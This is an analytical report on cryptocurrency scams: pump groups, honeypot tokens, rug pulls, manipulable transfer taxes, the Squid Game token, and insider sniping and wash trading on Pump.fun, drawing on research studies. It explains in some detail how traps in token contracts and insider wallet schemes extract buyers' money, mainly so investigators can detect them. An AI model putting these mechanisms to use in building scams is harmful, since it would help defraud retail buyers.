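Pumps brought exchanges trading fees, but could also freeze their websites and make their markets look rigged. The exchange Yobit openly organised three pumps in 2018. Bittrex, a US exchange, announced in late 2017 that it would punish people who took part in market manipulation. La Morgia and colleagues counted more than 50 pumps on Bittrex in the five months before the announcement and 31 in almost a year afterwards.

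The monthly count fell from over ten to about three, and the warning probably contributed, but groups still used other exchanges. In Xu and Livshits's later sample, only 5% of pumps were on Bittrex, while 51% were on Cryptopia and 27% on Yobit. When pumps on Yobit stopped for several months, those on Cryptopia increased. After hackers attacked Cryptopia in January 2019, groups returned to Yobit.

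Li, Shin and Wang used two changes in exchanges' policies on pumps as natural experiments. They found evidence that pumps reduce a coin's liquidity and price, so an exchange that tolerates them may be damaging its own market. La Morgia and colleagues suggested that exchanges halt trading in a coin after a very large price move. Exchanges can also identify the culprits more easily than researchers can, because they know which customer placed each order.

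### From pumps to honeypots

Groups that moved to decentralised exchanges no longer had a company that could close their accounts. Cernera and colleagues found 83 Telegram channels that advertised 3,677 pumps on such exchanges between May 2021 and January 2025. Nearly all the pumps were on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain with low fees that Binance launched in 2020. In 71.5% of the pumps, the target was a honeypot token, which members could buy but not sell.

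Cernera and colleagues identified these tokens by recreating the blockchain as it was when each pump began and simulating a purchase and a sale. The method should be fairly reliable, because it flagged 90% of 1,859 tokens that other researchers had labelled honeypots and none of 967 tokens on a reviewed list.

On 11 October 2022, a channel announced a token called VAULT, and 33 addresses spent about $1,589 on it but received no tokens. Wallets funded by the token's creator then traded it, producing a price chart that looked like a normal pump. The channel advertised a 2,000% rise and deleted the token's address from its announcement, which made the claim hard to check. The creator withdrew the money from the token's liquidity pool and used it to finance another token. Cernera and colleagues traced 27 such operations over 45 days and found that they made $80,069 in total.

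The token's creator and associated wallets made a profit in 99.3% of honeypot operations, averaging $2,721 and totalling $7.1 million. In ordinary pumps, 60.4% of addresses that bought in the week before made money, with an average gain of $481. Cernera and colleagues conclude that honeypots are much more profitable for organisers. That is plausible, but the early buyers in ordinary pumps included people unconnected with the organisers, and an organiser could have used several addresses.

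From mid-2022 onward, honeypots almost entirely replaced ordinary pumps in this sample. The researchers searched for channels between November 2024 and January 2025, so they would have missed any that had already disappeared. They excluded pumps on centralised exchanges, and they could not prove that the channels' administrators had created the tokens. But creators had deployed 91% of the honeypot tokens within 48 hours of the pump, and several channels repeatedly promoted tokens from the same few addresses, which would be hard to explain without cooperation.

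The switch to honeypots is also relevant to why people join. Only 13.7% of the outside buyers came out ahead, and their average gain was $13. A gambler would have little reason to buy such a token knowingly, and a plan to sell quickly fails if the buyer cannot sell. Gambling and overconfidence may have drawn these people to the channels, but most of them probably did not know the token was a honeypot.

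## Tokens coded to trap their buyers, 2018–2023

The honeypot tokens that Telegram groups promoted worked because their creators wrote the trading rules. A token's contract on Ethereum or BNB Smart Chain must include a few standard functions, such as one that transfers tokens, but the creator writes the code inside them. A transfer function can therefore block some transfers or keep part of the tokens. Chen and colleagues note that creators cannot add such rules to Solana's shared token program.

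### Exchanges that list anything

A centralised exchange can reject a token whose code looks dangerous, but Uniswap and PancakeSwap (the main DEX on BNB Smart Chain) let anyone open a pool for a new token, choose its starting price and let others trade it within seconds. PancakeSwap's developers adapted Uniswap's public code, so the same schemes work on both. Shutting down a DEX's website would not stop trading, because people can use its contracts directly.

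*Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and Sniper Bots* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2023) counted 323,863 tokens on Ethereum and 1,078,016 on BNB Smart Chain over each blockchain's full history up to March 2022, while price-tracking sites listed about 13,000 cryptocurrencies. Nearly 60% of the tokens on each blockchain were active for less than a day.

Nobody checked the tokens' names either. An earlier version of the study, *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2022), found 22,002 rug-pull tokens on BNB Smart Chain that used the name of an existing cryptocurrency, and others called Amazon or SpaceX. Uniswap and PancakeSwap warned users who selected an unofficial pair, but many harmless tokens triggered the same warning.

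### Traps for would-be thieves

Before DEXs became popular in 2020, scammers hid traps in contracts that tempted people to steal. Ferreira Torres, Steichen and State studied these contracts in *The Art of The Scam* (2019). The creator left ether in a contract with an apparent mistake that seemed to let anyone take all of it by first sending some ether. A second, hidden trick blocked the withdrawal, and the creator collected both the bait and the victim's ether. Programmers called these contracts honeypots, a name later also used for tokens that buyers cannot sell.

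In one type, the contract appeared to pay out everything it held to anyone who sent at least that much. But Ethereum adds a payment to a contract's balance before running the code, so the payment was always smaller than the balance. Other creators exploited Etherscan, a website that displays Ethereum contracts and transactions. It used to cut off long lines of code at the edge of a box, so they could hide the instruction that blocked the withdrawal by putting a row of spaces before it.

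Ferreira Torres and colleagues wrote a tool that works through the possible paths in a contract's compiled code and looks for eight such tricks. They ran it on 151,935 distinct programs from about 2 million contracts created up to October 2018. It flagged 460 programs, which accounted for 690 contracts, including identical copies. The researchers could get readable source code for 323 of the flagged programs and confirmed 282 (87%) as honeypots. This check did not measure how many honeypots the tool missed, and the tool could not recognise any trick other than those eight.

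Only about 37% of the 282 confirmed honeypots caught anyone, and their creators made a total of $90,118 from 240 addresses, an average of about $375 each. The researchers counted an address as a victim if it put in more than it got back, unless it had created the contract or been the first to fund it. Some of the 240 addresses may have belonged to creators testing their own traps.

Most of this bait appealed only to people who could read code and were willing to exploit a mistake, although some contracts looked like simple lotteries. A token on a DEX could attract anyone who saw its price rising. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023), a study of Uniswap tokens with hidden traps, found both simple and advanced techniques.

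### Emptying the pool

A creator who holds the LP tokens can withdraw the liquidity without any malicious code, and buyers can trade the token normally until that happens. Investigators can easily find the withdrawal because the pool's event log, a public list of the contract's actions, records each deposit and withdrawal and the address responsible.

On 7 June 2021, someone created a token called OnlyFans, after the subscription website, on BNB Smart Chain. Twelve seconds later, the creator put 20 BNB, about $7,180, into a pool with some of the tokens. The first buyer arrived six seconds later, and twelve addresses spent 2.67 BNB in total. Two hours after creating the token, the creator withdrew all 22.67 BNB, a profit of about $958 before fees. Cernera and colleagues traced the token to an address that had created 17,936 tokens under only 76 names.

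Even if the LP tokens are locked, a creator can empty the pool by minting (creating) new tokens and selling them. Some contracts let the owner mint at any time, through a function whose name may suggest something else. The supply looks fixed to buyers, and the lock may be genuine. In the example from the start of this report, buyers had brought the pool to 40 ETH and 250,000 tokens. A deployer who minted 10 million more tokens and sold them would take about 39 ETH and leave less than 1 ETH in the pool.

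Standard token contracts log newly minted tokens as a transfer from the zero address, which nobody controls. A dishonest contract may omit this entry, but the ledger then shows someone selling more tokens than they received.

### Blocking and taxing sales

A holder sells a token on a DEX by transferring it to the pool. A honeypot token's contract can therefore let everyone buy but reject transfers to the pool from all except a few approved addresses. Other contracts let the owner blacklist buyers after they have paid.

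A buyer's purchase goes through, and the price often rises steadily because hardly anyone can sell. The wallet may show a large profit that the buyer cannot collect. The fraud is easier to see in the trade history than in the price chart, because all the sales come from a handful of addresses, often funded by the creator. Victims' attempts to sell may also appear on the blockchain as failed transactions, though many wallets warn that a transaction will fail before sending it. If the contract has a blacklist, an investigator can compare when the contract's owner added each address with when that address bought.

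Buyers can also test for a honeypot by simulating a purchase and sale, but the result applies only to the address and moment tested, because the owner of a token with a blacklist function can block a buyer later.

A transfer tax is harder to notice because sales still go through. The contract keeps a percentage of the tokens in each trade, and some legitimate projects use a tax of a few per cent to pay for development. The tax becomes dangerous when the contract lets the owner raise the rate after people have bought. Someone who sold 100,000 tokens into the example pool of 40 ETH would normally receive 11.4 ETH. With a 99% tax, only 1,000 tokens would reach the pool, and the seller would get 0.16 ETH. If the contract sent the other 99,000 tokens to the deployer, the deployer could sell them for about 11.3 ETH.

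The buyer sees a low tax at first, but later receives an unexpectedly small payment when selling. The ledger shows how the contract divided the tokens in each sale, which address changed the tax rate, and when. An owner who raises the tax just after a wave of purchases will find the timing hard to explain.

### Contracts that change, and false assurances

A smart contract's code normally stays the same once it is on the blockchain, but developers can work around this by splitting a token into two contracts. One has a permanent address and holds the balances, while the other contains the rules. An administrator can replace the second contract to fix mistakes, but also to add a sale restriction or a minting function after people have bought the token. A buyer who read the original rules may therefore have found nothing wrong. Both versions remain on the blockchain, so an investigator can compare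 them and date the change, which the permanent contract usually logs.

Some creators respond to these fears by claiming on a website or in a chat group that they have locked the liquidity. The claim may be false, or it may be true but misleading because the creator locked only a tenth of the LP tokens or locked them for only a week. This is one of the easier claims to check, because the ledger shows who holds the LP tokens and the lock contract contains the release date.

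Creators may also claim to have renounced ownership. The owner is the address that a contract allows to use its special powers, and renouncing usually means replacing it with the zero address. Etherscan may show a genuine record of this even though the contract gives the same powers to another address that the code does not call the owner. Ferreira Torres and colleagues found a related trick in 41 of the honeypots they confirmed. The code had two variables named "owner", and a victim who paid to become the owner changed the one that did not control the money. The clearest sign of a false renunciation is that someone later uses an owner's power, such as raising the tax. Until then, a buyer can find the second address only by reading the code.

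### The Squid Game token

SQUID was an unofficial token on BNB Smart Chain named after the Netflix series *Squid Game*. Its makers told buyers they could use it in an upcoming online game and win more tokens, which they could exchange for other currencies. It went on sale on 20 October 2021. By 30 October, the press was reporting a 100,000% gain in a week, along with a warning about the token.

Buyers discovered that they could not sell. On 1 November the price fell within minutes from $2,861 to a third of a cent, as the makers drained the liquidity. The press first estimated that they took $2 million, and later about $3.3 million. The makers sent the money through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' deposits to hide where each withdrawal came from. The project's website and social media accounts disappeared.

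The sale restriction kept buyers' money in the pool until the makers withdrew it. It also helps explain how the price reached $2,861 although the makers took only a few million dollars. One report put the rise at 23 million per cent, or about 230,000 times the starting price. In a constant-product pool where people only buy, the price is proportional to the square of the money in the pool, so the money would have to grow about 480 times, for example from about $7,000 to $3.3 million. The token's real history was probably less simple, but the calculation shows that a price like this does not require many buyers.

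There was evidence of a trap before the collapse. When a token has risen a thousandfold, many holders should want to sell at a profit, so a trade history with almost no sales by ordinary holders would have been suspicious. The makers could have described a sale restriction as part of the game, but that became much harder to believe once they had emptied the pool and vanished.

### How common the traps were

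In *Trade or Trick?*, Xia and colleagues made an early estimate of the number of scam tokens on Uniswap. According to Cernera and colleagues, the researchers began with tokens that a price-tracking site showed to be official or fake, added others connected to the known scams, and trained a machine-learning model on the result. Xia's team found over 11,000 scam tokens among 21,778 traded between May and December 2020, or about half. They estimated that the scammers had made at least $16 million from 39,762 potential victims, and that thousands of other addresses had been used to help them. Labelling tokens by their connections finds scams that no one has reported, but if one token is wrongly labelled a scam, the tokens connected to it can be mislabelled too.

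Cernera and colleagues used a stricter and simpler test. They examined tokens that had a pool but were active for less than a day. They called such a case a one-day rug pull if the pool had exactly one deposit and one withdrawal, and an address redeemed at least 99% of the LP tokens.

| | BNB Smart Chain | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| One-day tokens with a pool | 332,265 | 25,180 |
| One-day rug pulls | 272,349 | 21,742 |
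| Average cost if the creator did not trade | 0.03 BNB (about $10) | 0.2 ETH (about $400) |
| Average trade by other addresses | about $3 | about $360 |
| Share that made a profit | 39% | 62% |
| Total gains | $91 million | $150 million |

The last two rows cover slightly fewer operations: 266,340 on BNB Smart Chain and 21,594 on Ethereum. Among these, the average gain was about $340 on BNB Smart Chain and $6,900 on Ethereum. Most operations on BNB Smart Chain lost money, but each failure cost only a few dollars in fees, so a creator could keep trying until one succeeded.

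The total of about $240 million probably includes some of the creators' own money, because Cernera and colleagues treated each address as a different person. This could also partly explain why, on Ethereum, profitable operations gained 12 ETH on average when the creator's address traded back and forth to simulate demand, compared with 1.34 ETH when it did not trade. The fake activity may have attracted buyers, but creators who used it may also have had more money and more wallets.

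The count of rug pulls has errors in both directions. It includes over 22,000 pools in which nobody bought anything, some of which may have been trial runs. It excludes tokens that lasted more than a day, such as SQUID, and tokens whose makers only sold their holdings or withdrew the liquidity in stages. The test is good at finding one cheap and common scheme, but it cannot measure all rug pulls.

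### Repeat deployers and sniper bots

A small number of addresses created many of the tokens. On each blockchain, the busiest 1% of creators, whom Cernera and colleagues call token spammers, made over a fifth of all tokens. On BNB Smart Chain, 115 addresses carried out more than 100 one-day rug pulls each and together accounted for 19% of the total. The busiest carried out 16,102. Only one address on Ethereum passed 100, perhaps because each attempt cost about forty times as much there. Since a creator can use a new address for every token, these figures understate how often creators repeated the scheme.

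Cernera and colleagues suggest that sniper bots partly explain why so many tokens with no promotion, and often with a copied name, found buyers. These programs watch for new pools and buy immediately, to sell after the price rises. Some monitor the mempool, the queue of transactions waiting for a place on the blockchain, and can buy in the same block, or batch of transactions, as the creator's first deposit. The buyer who reached the OnlyFans pool within six seconds was probably a bot.

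The researchers looked for bots on BNB Smart Chain by selecting addresses that had traded in at least 100 rug-pull pools with an average delay of less than 15 seconds. Only 130 addresses qualified, but they had traded in 86.5% of the pools and made 24% of the trades. On Ethereum, a looser test found 64 addresses, which had traded in 30% of the pools. This method could misclassify a creator's own fast-buying wallet as a bot, but an address that traded in the pools of thousands of different creators is unlikely to belong to any one of them.

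Cernera and colleagues found 251,250 addresses on BNB Smart Chain that had traded in rug-pull pools they had not created, but some of these were bots, which makes the number of victims hard to estimate. Creators could not rely on the bots for profit, since about 61% of the operations failed to cover their fees even though bots traded in most of the pools.

### What code can prove

A dangerous function in a contract shows what its owner can do, but the owner may have a good reason for it. Companies that issue dollar-backed tokens use blacklists to freeze stolen money, and a project may need to mint tokens to pay rewards. The creator may not know the function is there. Ferreira Torres and colleagues found that 92% of the Ethereum contracts they collected were duplicates, and someone who copies a contract also copies any trap or mistake in it. A programming error can also block sales accidentally.

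An investigator therefore learns more by checking when the owner used the function, against whom, and whether the creator had told buyers about it.

Tokens with clean code can also be rug pulls. The creator of the OnlyFans token made a profit by withdrawing liquidity through the pool's standard contract. Chen and colleagues counted rug pulls on Solana, none of which needed custom token code.

Buyers often cannot read the code anyway. When Ferreira Torres and colleagues wrote, Etherscan had the source code for only about 50,000 contracts. The detector in *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* also needs source code. For tokens without it, the paper trains machine-learning models on tokens the detector has labelled, and reports very high accuracy. But these models may be poor at recognising traps that the detector misses. Scanners, which check tokens automatically for buyers,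 face the same problem.

Cernera and colleagues called the one-day pattern a fraud in the 2022 version of their paper, but wrote in the 2023 version that it cannot be considered one because the activity is unregulated. That is a weak reason, since general laws against obtaining money by deception do not depend on special rules for tokens. A better reason to hesitate to call it fraud is that fraud requires deception, and if sniper bots were the only buyers, the creator may have made no claims about the token.

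## Pump.fun and the mass production of memecoins, 2024

A creator launching a token on Ethereum had to put a contract on the blockchain, open a pool and deposit ETH in it. In January 2024, three English entrepreneurs opened Pump.fun, a launchpad on Solana that does all of this in one step. A user chooses a name, a ticker symbol and a picture, and anyone can then trade the token. The founders said they started the site because they were frustrated with memecoin trading and the risk of rug pulls.

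Pump.fun tokens have the same code, opening price and supply of one billion. The creator deposits nothing and receives no LP tokens, so has no liquidity to withdraw. The company makes its money from a fee on every trade. *Transaction Fees on Pump.fun*, a page by Fire Doji on the company's help site, lists token creation as free, or 0.025 SOL in network fees if the creator also buys some of the token.

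### The bonding curve

Pump.fun prices a new token before anyone has put money behind it by applying the constant-product rule to partly virtual reserves. According to Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026) in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, the curve starts with 1.073 billion tokens and 30 virtual SOL, which nobody deposited or can withdraw. Of those tokens, 793.1 million are real and for sale, and the other 279.9 million are virtual. Pump.fun keeps another 206.9 million real tokens for later.

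The product of the reserves is 30 × 1.073 billion, or 32.19 billion. Once buyers have taken all 793.1 million tokens, 279.9 million remain in the formula, so the SOL reserve must be 32.19 billion ÷ 279.9 million, or about 115. Subtracting the 30 virtual SOL leaves about 85 SOL paid in by buyers, excluding fees. The price is then about 14.7 times its starting level.

| SOL paid in | Tokens sold (millions) | Price, relative to the start | Share of tokens getting this far that later graduated |
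|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.66% |
| 20 | 429 | 2.8 | 10% |
| 50 | 671 | 7.1 | 35% |
| 70 | 751 | 11.1 | 64% |
| 85 | 793 | 14.7 | 100% |

The first 1 SOL buys 34.6 million tokens and the last buys about 2.5 million. If all holders sold their tokens back to the curve, they would together receive what they had paid in, less fees, but the first sellers would get the best prices.

The last column comes from tokens that Marino and colleagues tracked in September 2025. They also calculated the chance of graduation a buyer would need to break even by holding until then. Someone who buys when the curve has 20 SOL would multiply their money by 5.3 at graduation, so they need a 19% chance, but the actual chance was 10%. At 70 SOL they need 76%, and the actual chance was 64%. This calculation ignores fees and treats every token that fails to graduate as a total loss, which overstates the losses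 of buyers who would have sold earlier.

### Graduation and the shallower pool

When buyers have paid in 85 SOL, the token graduates, meaning that Pump.fun puts this money and the 206.9 million reserved tokens into an ordinary liquidity pool. In 2024 the new pool was on Raydium, a large Solana DEX, but in 2025 Pump.fun began sending graduated tokens to its own DEX, PumpSwap. Half of the graduated tokens that Marino and colleagues studied had graduated within about 4.4 minutes of creation.

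The price stays almost the same at graduation, because 85 ÷ 206.9 million is almost equal to 115 ÷ 279.9 million. But the 30 virtual SOL disappear, so the new pool is shallower and each sale moves the price further. Before fees, a holder of 100 million tokens would receive 30.3 SOL by selling just before graduation and 27.7 SOL by selling just after. If all the buyers sold just before graduation, they would get back their 85 SOL, but if they all sold just after, they would get 67.4 SOL and the other 17.6 would stay in the pool.

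Marino and colleagues argue that this gives creators and other early buyers a reason to sell before graduation. They defined a dump as a sudden price fall far outside a token's earlier movements, and found at least one in 92% of the 184,282 tokens with 30 or more trades. That suggests sudden falls are routine, but the test does not separate planned exits from other large sales. The difference in depth may not be the main cause, because it costs the holder of 100 million tokens less than 9%, which is small compared with the risk that somebody else sells first.

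Graduation is a weak filter for low-quality tokens because it depends only on how much SOL has come in, though Mancino (2025) writes in *The Memecoin Phenomenon* that it helps screen them out. One person with 85 SOL, about $17,000 in September 2025, could graduate a token alone. Marino and colleagues found that tokens that reached a given level in only a few trades were much more likely to graduate than those that needed hundreds. They read this as strong early demand, but a few large purchases could also come from the creator's own wallets.

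### Fraud without custom code

Creators who use Solana's original token program, SPL Token, can choose settings but cannot write their own transfer rules. Chen and colleagues conclude that rug pulls on Solana therefore depend on how insiders behave, not on hidden code. Some insiders use a type of Raydium pool that lets them deposit the new token without any SOL. Each early purchase then raises the price, and buyers may come to think it can only go up.

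In the original program, a creator who keeps the freeze authority can still lock any holder's account, which prevents the holder from selling or transferring the token, much like a blacklist in an Ethereum contract. Few of the rug pulls that Chen and colleagues labelled relied on freezing, perhaps because it works just as well for the creator to sell, and selling doesn't require a power that a careful buyer can check for. According to Marino and colleagues, Pump.fun's standard tokens do not allow transfer limits, so a creator who wants to freeze buyers has to make the token another way.

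Solana's newer token program, Token-2022, has optional features, or extensions, that can reproduce several of the Ethereum traps. Chen and colleagues call traps in the token's code infeasible on Solana, but that is true only of the original program. The extensions listed by Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, include a fee on every transfer, which resembles an Ethereum transfer tax. Another extension freezes new holders' accounts by default. The freeze authority can change this default later, as the security firm Neodyme explains, so early buyers may be able to sell while later ones cannot.

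The most dangerous extension is probably the permanent delegate. According to Solana's *What Is a Permanent Delegate?*, this address can move or burn (destroy) tokens in any holder's account, and the holder cannot revoke its power. In September 2024, a trader bought a token called RED that had this extension, and someone burned the trader's tokens seven seconds later, according to Coinspeaker's *Solana Scammers Are Burning Tokens from Inside User Wallets*. Burning a buyer's tokens leaves the buyer's money in the pool, where whoever controls the liquidity can take it.

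These extensions also have honest uses, such as recovering stolen tokens. Solana's *Quickstart* for new issuers includes a template for companies with legal obligations, which has pausable transfers, a permanent delegate and accounts that start frozen. Buyers can check for these extensions before buying. Chainstack notes that a creator cannot add most of them after creating the token. The wallet app Phantom displays a warning if a token has a permanent delegate.

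Pump.fun began offering Token-2022 for new tokens on 11 November 2025, according to its *pump-public-docs*. The announcement presents Token-2022 as a new standard for creating tokens and storing their names and pictures, and describes no new powers for creators over buyers' accounts. Analysts can therefore no longer treat Token-2022 as a warning sign by itself, and have to check which extensions a token uses.

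### How many tokens

Pump.fun users had created over 3 million tokens by November 2024, according to Mancino. On the busiest day of the fourth quarter they created 69,046, or 71.1% of all new tokens on Solana. That percentage is a one-day peak, though people often quote it as Pump.fun's market share. Pump.fun tokens made up 40% to 67.4% of Solana's daily DEX transactions but rarely more than half of the money traded, which suggests that the typical trade was small. The number of addresses using Pump.fun each day rose from about 60,000 in early October to a peak of 260,000 in November.

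*Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (Gafarov, 2026) has the most recent count, 200,443 launches in 88.3 hours at the end of September 2026, or about 38 a minute.

| Study | Period | Launches | Launches per day | How far the tokens got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancino | October – December 2024 | 69,046 on the busiest day | 69,046 at the peak | graduations were under 2% of launches, day by day |
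| Marino and colleagues | September 2025 | 655,770 | about 21,900 | 4,338 graduated (0.66%) |
| Gafarov | 26–30 September 2026 | 200,443 | about 54,500 | 2.4% of tokens with complete records reached 60 SOL |

Each study uses a different denominator, so the last column does not show a trend. Mancino divided each day's graduations by that day's launches, though some of the graduating tokens may have launched earlier. Marino and colleagues followed only tokens created during the month. Gafarov's percentage excludes about a quarter of launches, nearly all of which had no recorded trades after creation, so it is higher than it would be for all launches.

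Gafarov also counted 5,862 graduations in his window, equal to 2.9% of the 200,443 launches. The graduation rate of the new tokens must be lower, because every graduate has to pass 60 SOL and only 2.4% of new tokens did so. Some of the graduates were probably launched before the window began. Most tokens fell far short of the threshold. Even among those with complete records, 53% never had more than 1 SOL in their curve.

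Chen and colleagues excluded Pump.fun tokens that failed at this stage and never got an ordinary pool, partly because a security firm had already classed 98.6% of the site's tokens as worthless. The 76% that they labelled rug pulls is therefore a share of tokens that reached a DEX, not of all tokens created on Pump.fun.

Graduation is also a poor indicator of whether money stays in a token. The 4,338 tokens that graduated in September 2025 had to collect about 370,000 SOL, or $74 million, to reach the threshold. At the end of the month, only about 160,000 SOL remained in the markets for all 655,770 tokens combined, so sellers had taken out more than half of what the graduates alone had collected.

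### Who collects the fees

Pump.fun originally took about 1% of every trade on the curve and 6 SOL from each token that graduated. It dropped the graduation fee in 2025, according to Blockworks' *Pump.fun (Bonding Curve)*. It now charges 1.25% per trade on the curve, keeping 0.95% and giving the token's creator 0.30%. Someone who buys and then sells at the same quoted price therefore loses about 2.5% to fees.

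Press reports put Pump.fun's total revenue at over $250 million by late 2024 and nearly $800 million by mid-2025. Most of it came from trading fees, which the company collects whether a token's buyers make or lose money. It therefore benefits from many launches and trades even if almost every token fails. In July 2025, Pump.fun raised about $1.3 billion by selling its own token.

In May 2025, Pump.fun began paying creators fees from trades on its curves and in the pools it set up for graduated tokens. At first PumpSwap paid them 0.05% of each trade. At April's trading volume of $11.2 billion, that would have come to about $5.6 million a month across all creators, according to The Block's *Pump.Fun’s DEX PumpSwap introduces revenue-sharing for token creators*.

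By September 2025 creators' fee rates were much higher. A token graduates at a market capitalisation of about 411 SOL, when the creator still gets 0.30% of each trade. Once the capitalisation passes 420 SOL, the creator's share rises to 0.95%, then gradually falls to 0.05% for the largest tokens.

Creators can earn these fees without selling their tokens, but nothing stops them from doing both. The fees also make wash trading cheaper. A creator who trades through their own wallets gets the creator fee back, so the net cost is 0.95% of each trade on the curve but only 0.25% just above 420 SOL. The advertised fee of over 1% therefore may not have deterred a creator from faking demand.

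In 2026, Pump.fun let creators divide their fees among several recipients or give them to traders as cashback. It later stopped creators from changing the division once they had set it. Until then, a creator could have attracted buyers by assigning fees to a charity or a well-known developer, then changed the recipient. The record of fee recipients may also lead investigators to a beneficiary who never traded the token.

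### Rival launchpads

Moonshot was competing with Pump.fun by late 2024, though it produced far fewer tokens. Raydium later opened its own launchpad, LaunchLab. Trades on LaunchLab's curve can carry separate fees for Raydium, the website that hosts the launch, the creator and whoever referred the trader, according to Raydium's *LaunchLab & CPMM fee reference*.

Pump.fun's constants do not apply to these rivals. Raydium's LaunchLab also uses a constant-product curve with virtual reserves by default, but it supports two others, one with a fixed price and one whose price rises linearly. With a fixed price, the first buyer on the curve pays the same as the last. Meteora's *Dynamic Bonding Curve Overview* describes a system that lets other companies run launchpads on Meteora, a Solana DEX. Each company sets its own curve and graduation threshold, and can earn fees before and after graduation.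 Analysts therefore need each launch's settings to work out what insiders paid.

### What a fair launch prevents

Pump.fun's main defence is that every token has a "fair launch", with no advance sale and no allocation for the creator's team. Mancino accepts the claim that this prevents rug pulls. The claim is largely true of rug pulls in which the creator withdraws the liquidity. The creator cannot withdraw the money in the curve, and when a token graduated to Raydium, Pump.fun permanently locked the liquidity by burning the LP tokens. The standard code also rules out the usual honeypot tricks. Anyone can still open another pool for a graduated token on a different DEX and later withdraw the liquidity from that pool, but this would not empty the main pool.

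The design does not prevent soft rug pulls, because the creator can buy before anyone else and sell later. Going by Gafarov's figures, creators bought some of their own token at launch in roughly three-fifths of cases. Unlike a team with a free allocation, they paid for these tokens, but at the lowest prices on the curve. The first 5% of the supply costs about 1.5 SOL.

In November 2024, a 13-year-old promoted a new token on a Pump.fun livestream, then sold about 5% of the supply for roughly $50,000. He had no access to the liquidity and didn't need any malicious code.

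Pump.fun's founders have acknowledged that soft rug pulls are hard to prevent technically. They said the site instead helps users judge the risk by showing how much of a token its largest holders own. That would expose a creator who keeps their whole holding in one wallet, but a creator can split it across many wallets that look like separate small buyers.

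## Insider holdings, sniper bots and bundled buys, 2024–2026

A creator who buys through many wallets can get the cheapest tokens on a bonding curve, at later buyers' expense, without appearing to hold much of the supply.

An insider who spends the first 2 SOL on a new Pump.fun token gets about 67 million tokens, ignoring fees. If other people then spend 20 SOL, the insider can sell everything for about 5.1 SOL, a profit of 3.1 SOL. The curve now has 16.9 real SOL left, so if the others all sold, they would together lose 3.1 SOL, the same amount the insider gained.

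In the table below, the others always spend 20 SOL in total, and the insider always sells before they do.

| Insider's purchase | Tokens bought (millions) | Sale proceeds (SOL) | Profit (SOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SOL, before anyone else | 67 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 SOL, after others have spent 10 SOL | 38 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 SOL, after others have spent all 20 SOL | 25 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 13.5 SOL, before anyone else | 333 | 25.2 | 11.7 |

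The last row shows an insider who buys a third of the token's supply and takes more than half of what the others spend. Such holdings may be common. *MELT* (Hu, Tekin and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of memecoin launches on Solana, links accounts that the same party controls. Gafarov reports in his summary of the dataset that coordinated accounts hold, on average, more than a third of a token's supply.

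### How insiders get in first

*Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies* (Ding, Luo and Xu, 2025) puts the useful window for sniper bots on Pump.fun at the first five blocks after a token's creation, or 0.4 to 2 seconds. Some snipers are strangers who compete with the creator for cheap tokens, while others are deployer-funded wallets, which the creator supplies with SOL to buy the token. In a bundled buy, someone submits purchases by several wallets together, often so that they go through in the same block as the token's creation.

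These methods leave traces, such as several wallets that received SOL from the same address shortly before a launch, bought in the same block, and later sent their proceeds to one destination (analysts call this last step consolidation). Wash trading shows up as repeated purchases and sales of equal size, sometimes between wallets with a common source of money. Any one of these traces can have an innocent explanation, because thousands of unrelated people withdraw SOL from the same exchange and different people's bots may react to the same launch in the same second. The evidence is much stronger when the same few wallets share their funding source, timing and cash-out address, especially if the deployer funded them.

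Pine Analytics, a research firm, found over 15,000 Pump.fun launches in which deployers had funded wallets to snipe their own tokens, BeInCrypto reported in 2025. The wallets were active mostly during US trading hours and followed standard routines. The real number of such launches may be higher, because researchers can count only those where they can trace a wallet's funding to the deployer.

A buyer has much less information than a researcher. Pump.fun flags purchases made in the block where a token is created as possible bot activity, according to Ding and colleagues. But *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) notes that the site's token cards do not show whether a creator has launched hundreds of earlier tokens or whether the early buyers are related.

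### What hidden holdings and fake demand earn

Ding and colleagues studied 6,000 Pump.fun tokens, half launched before Donald Trump's memecoin in January 2025 and half after it. They chose equal numbers of tokens that nobody bought, tokens that attracted some buyers but failed, and tokens that graduated, then weighted the results to represent all launches. They grouped wallets connected by transfers to estimate each trader's profit.

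"Rat bots" are a creator's hidden wallets that buy in the creation block. Creators without rat bots made an average of $104 per token, and those with them made $161 more. Competing snipers reduced a creator's profit by about $54. Creators started about half of the sell-offs, and whichever side held more cheaply bought tokens was more likely to sell first. Among traders with consistent profits, 19.2% were creators and 16.0% were snipers, compared with 0.8% and 1.0% of traders with consistent losses.

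The rat-bot test assumes that only the creator can buy a token in the block that creates it. Gafarov's data cast some doubt on this. He found a set of 85 wallets that bought tokens from 2,454 creators, usually in the same block as the token's first trade. The creators may have used a shared service, or one person may have had many creator addresses. But if outsiders can also buy in the creation block, Ding and colleagues have counted some strangers' wallets as the creator's.

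Fake demand seems to bring in real traders quickly. Ding and colleagues tracked tokens minute by minute before and after a bot first appeared, and compared them with tokens that had no such bot at the time. The number of traders rose by about 98% when wash trading began and by about 116% when bots began posting comments. Some of the extra traders could be the manipulator's own wallets, if no transfers connected them. Other traders' bots may also respond to fake activity, since *Manufactured Authenticity* cites trading-bot manuals that suggest buying based on how many replies and holders a token has.

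About 4% of tokens had wash trading, and their creators made about $432 more on average. Other traders lost less on average, $4.47 instead of $6.37, because wash trading brought in more people to share the losses and gave some of them longer to get out. It did not make the tokens a better investment for these traders as a group.

Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, report a much higher rate of manipulation because they looked at tokens whose price had risen. They collected 34,988 memecoins, mostly on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, Solana and Base, from websites that track token prices, and followed them for three months from October 2024. The price of 707 tokens more than doubled, and 82.6% of these showed signs of artificial growth (82.89% in the paper's later version).

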